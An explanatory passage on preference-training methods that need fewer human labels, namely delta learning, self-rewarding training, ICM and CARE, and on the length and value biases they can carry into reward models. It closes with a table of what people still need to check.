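Before preference training, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training it to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one raised the average to 63.4, although the 3-billion-parameter model itself scored only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data instead gave 63.0. For that data, GPT-4o had chosen the best answers from much stronger models, at a cost of about $10,000.

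This works because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, as Geng and colleagues show with an example about formatting. A Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

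If a larger model's answers are more accurate and slightly longer than a smaller model's, DPO can exaggerate the length as well as the accuracy. A bias that both models have to the same degree should roughly cancel out, but the model being trained will learn a bias that is stronger in the larger model.

The paper also proves that the method works in a simple classification problem. If a student is right 80% of the time and its two teachers 70% and 60%, then with more than 2,000 features at least 90% of such pairs of teachers will improve the student. The proof assumes the teachers are drawn at random, which makes their errors nearly unrelated to the student's. Language models trained on much of the same text share many errors, so the proof is weaker evidence that the method works for them.

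The pairs also have to be chosen with some care. Benefits stopped growing once the average quality gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the policy worse. Melikidze and colleagues found that the method worked only with DPO, although Geng and colleagues report success with SimPO too. Model size is a poor guide to quality in fields where both models are weak, and experts' labels are most valuable in those fields.

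### A model that judges its own answers

In self-rewarding training, a single model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them when prompted to act as a judge, and then trains with DPO on preference pairs made from those scores. Yuan, Pang and colleagues repeated this three times with Llama 2 70B in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). The model became better at following instructions and at judging, and it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0.

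An AI judge scores that benchmark, and the WorldPM team found that the judge's scores closely track answer length unless the evaluator corrects for length. The method works less well on tasks with checkable answers. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing versions do poorly on mathematics.

A simplified model shows what the loop does to existing preferences. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) takes the reward for an answer to be the log of the probability that the current policy gives it. If the penalty for changing the policy has a strength of 1, each round squares the odds between two answers:

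$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(A)}{\pi_{t+1}(B)} = \left(\frac{\pi_t(A)}{\pi_t(B)}\right)^2$$

If the policy chooses A over B 60% of the time, that share rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This improves the policy only if A is the better answer, which nothing in the loop checks. A real self-rewarding model judges in words and may rate a good answer highly even if it seldom writes one, so it could correct some of its mistakes. It will have trouble correcting those it also makes when judging.

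A developer can improve the loop's starting point by first training the policy on a small set of human labels. The policy then labels new pairs using its own implicit DPO scores and is trained again on the combined set. This extends a few thousand human judgments to many more comparisons, but it also extends the annotators' biases, and the extra labels can make a preference shared by a handful of people appear widely held.

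### Searching for labels that fit together

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* replaces this loop with a search over a whole set of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that a pretrained model already understands ideas like helpfulness and only has to apply them consistently. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for the labels $D$ with the highest value of

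$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - \text{number of contradictions}$$

The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model can predict the label $y_i$ of each example $x_i$ after seeing all the other labeled examples. A contradiction occurs when, for example, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" are both marked true. Without the contradiction term, the algorithm could score highly by giving every example the same label, and it almost always did so on preference data.

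Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the others.
3. Fix any contradictions, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if $U$ rises. If $U$ falls by $\Delta$, keep it anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$.
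5. Lower $T$ and repeat.

The fourth step lets the search escape a bad start. With the paper's settings, the algorithm accepts a drop of 5 about 61% of the time at the beginning and 2% of the time after a thousand steps. The algorithm needed only two to four steps per example on average.

On comparisons from the Alpaca dataset, a Llama model trained on ICM's labels agreed with the majority of four annotators 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% when trained on single human labels and 65.2% when trained on GPT-4o's labels. The gain of 2.5 points over single human labels is modest, but ICM was given no labels. On school maths and common misconceptions, training on ICM's labels also came within about a point of training on the correct answers.

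### Against production-grade human labels

Each of Alpaca's human labels came from a single crowdworker, so they aren't very hard to beat. Wen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, also compared ICM with the company's production-grade labels. They used a version of ICM adapted to longer texts to label 5,000 pairs, then trained a reward model on them.

With Claude 4 Sonnet as the base model, this reward model beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on RewardBench, but on average it did worse than one trained on human labels for all 5,000 pairs. The difference was clearest on two difficult test sets, where the model trained on all the human labels reached 66% accuracy and most of the others were close to guessing. One of these sets consists largely of subtly flawed answers written to mislead a judge. Good human labels seem to have helped most where superficial cues are misleading.

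The researchers then trained a chat assistant with each reward model. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the unsupervised one ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the result shows that ICM can reproduce much of what the company already rewards, but users might still prefer one assistant over the other.

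ICM fails when the developer wants labels based on a criterion the pretrained model wouldn't apply on its own. In one test, the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM's accuracy was no higher than chance. This test is artificial, but a company's policy on when to refuse a request could be just as hard to guess.

A more worrying possibility, which the poems don't test, is that ICM could adopt a coherent but biased rule such as "the longer answer is better". Labels that follow this rule never contradict one another and are easy to predict from other examples. If the pretrained model associates length with helpfulness, ICM has no basis for rejecting the rule. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that coherence helps because it favours labels that are likely under the pretrained model, which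 guards against fitting accidents in a small dataset. The same mechanism would also favour the pretrained model's biases.

### What a few true labels can repair

The clearest evidence of problems with labels that a model makes for itself comes from maths and logic, where researchers can check the labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a method that has a model answer each problem several times, treats the most common answer as correct, and rewards the attempts that gave it.

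Models trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers used as labels had already been getting less accurate, because training on a wrong answer made the model more likely to repeat it. Training remained stable when the researchers hid the wrong labels, which is good evidence that those labels caused the deterioration.

Buying the correct answer helps more for some problems than for others. Suppose that five of eight attempts give the answer 12 and three give 15:

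| Correct answer | Effect of the majority label | Value of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Rewards the right attempts | 0 |
| 15 | Rewards the wrong attempts and penalises the right ones | 5.7 |
| 20 | Rewards some wrong attempts over others | 2.8 |

The last column shows the paper's measure of a true label's value, which is the distance between the training signals from the true label and the majority label. This value is highest when the model sometimes finds the right answer but its majority answer is wrong. In the researchers' tests, correcting the labels with the highest values worked best. Training still collapsed when they used the same budget to correct labels chosen at random or by how the model's answers were distributed.

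A developer can't calculate this value without knowing the true label, so Wang and colleagues train two small networks to estimate it. One predicts whether the majority label is right, and the other predicts how much a correction would help. Their method, CARE, obtains true labels for 20% of the problems, keeps the majority labels that look reliable and discards the rest. It consistently did better than training without true labels and came much closer to training with all of them.

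This is active learning sensibly aimed at the model's own mistakes rather than at close calls. Applying it to preferences would be harder, because they have no correct answers to check against.

### Fewer human labels, other human biases

The forum votes give some support to the idea that a reward model trained on fewer human labels will have less human bias. StackExchange voters favoured longer replies and more Markdown formatting, and early in training WorldPM exaggerated both preferences. It was right 82% of the time when the longer reply had won and 57% of the time when the shorter one had. As it trained on more votes, its accuracy on pairs where the shorter reply had won rose steadily, and it began choosing shorter answers. Large amounts of cheap data can therefore reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut it has learned.

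But WorldPM's predictions were still more closely related to length than the votes were. Even a model that fit the votes perfectly would have reproduced the voters' own preference for length and any other biases in the votes. For instance, early replies have more time to collect votes, and people who vote on programming questions are hardly representative of a chatbot's users.

Methods without votes or labels rely more on the pretrained model, which has its own value biases. Christian, Thompson and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. A Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored "Freedom"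 highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The pattern held across 54 versions of the question and a standard psychological word list. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations). Christian and colleagues found the same split in the pretrained Gemma and Llama models, before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models with different kinds and amounts of preference data, the difference was "surprisingly durable".

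One-word answers differ greatly from the paragraphs that annotators compare, so it's unclear how much this matters to users. Still, it suggests that using fewer labels could strengthen the inherited bias. If the base model's leaning counts for as much as 10,000 labels, it accounts for 9% of the result when a developer adds 100,000 human labels and 91% when the developer adds 1,000.

These leanings also come from people, since the base models learned them mostly from text that people wrote. A developer who stops paying annotators therefore exchanges the biases of a known group for those of unknown writers. The developer could at least survey the annotators, replace them or ask them to explain a choice.

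### What people still have to check

None of these methods removes the need for human judgment, although some of them move it from training to testing:

| Method | Human input used in training | What people still need to check |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM | Forum votes, then ordinary preference labels | Whether the scores suit the intended users, especially on matters of taste |
| POLAR | 150,000 rankings | Whether the reference answers are good, and whether equally good answers in another style score fairly |
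| Delta learning | No new labels | Whether the larger model really is better in the field, and how else its answers differ |
| Self-rewarding training | No new labels during the loop | Whether people also think the answers are improving |
| ICM | A description of the task and a rule about contradictions | Whether the model has understood the description as intended |
| CARE | Correct answers to 20% of the problems | Accuracy on other problems with known answers |

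A test set of 2,000 human comparisons, the size priced in the previous section, measures a reward model's accuracy to within about two percentage points. To expose biases that annotators may share with the model, some of the budget should go to pairs in which the longer, more confident or more agreeable answer is known to be wrong. The annotators who judge these pairs should have the time and tools to find out why that answer is wrong.
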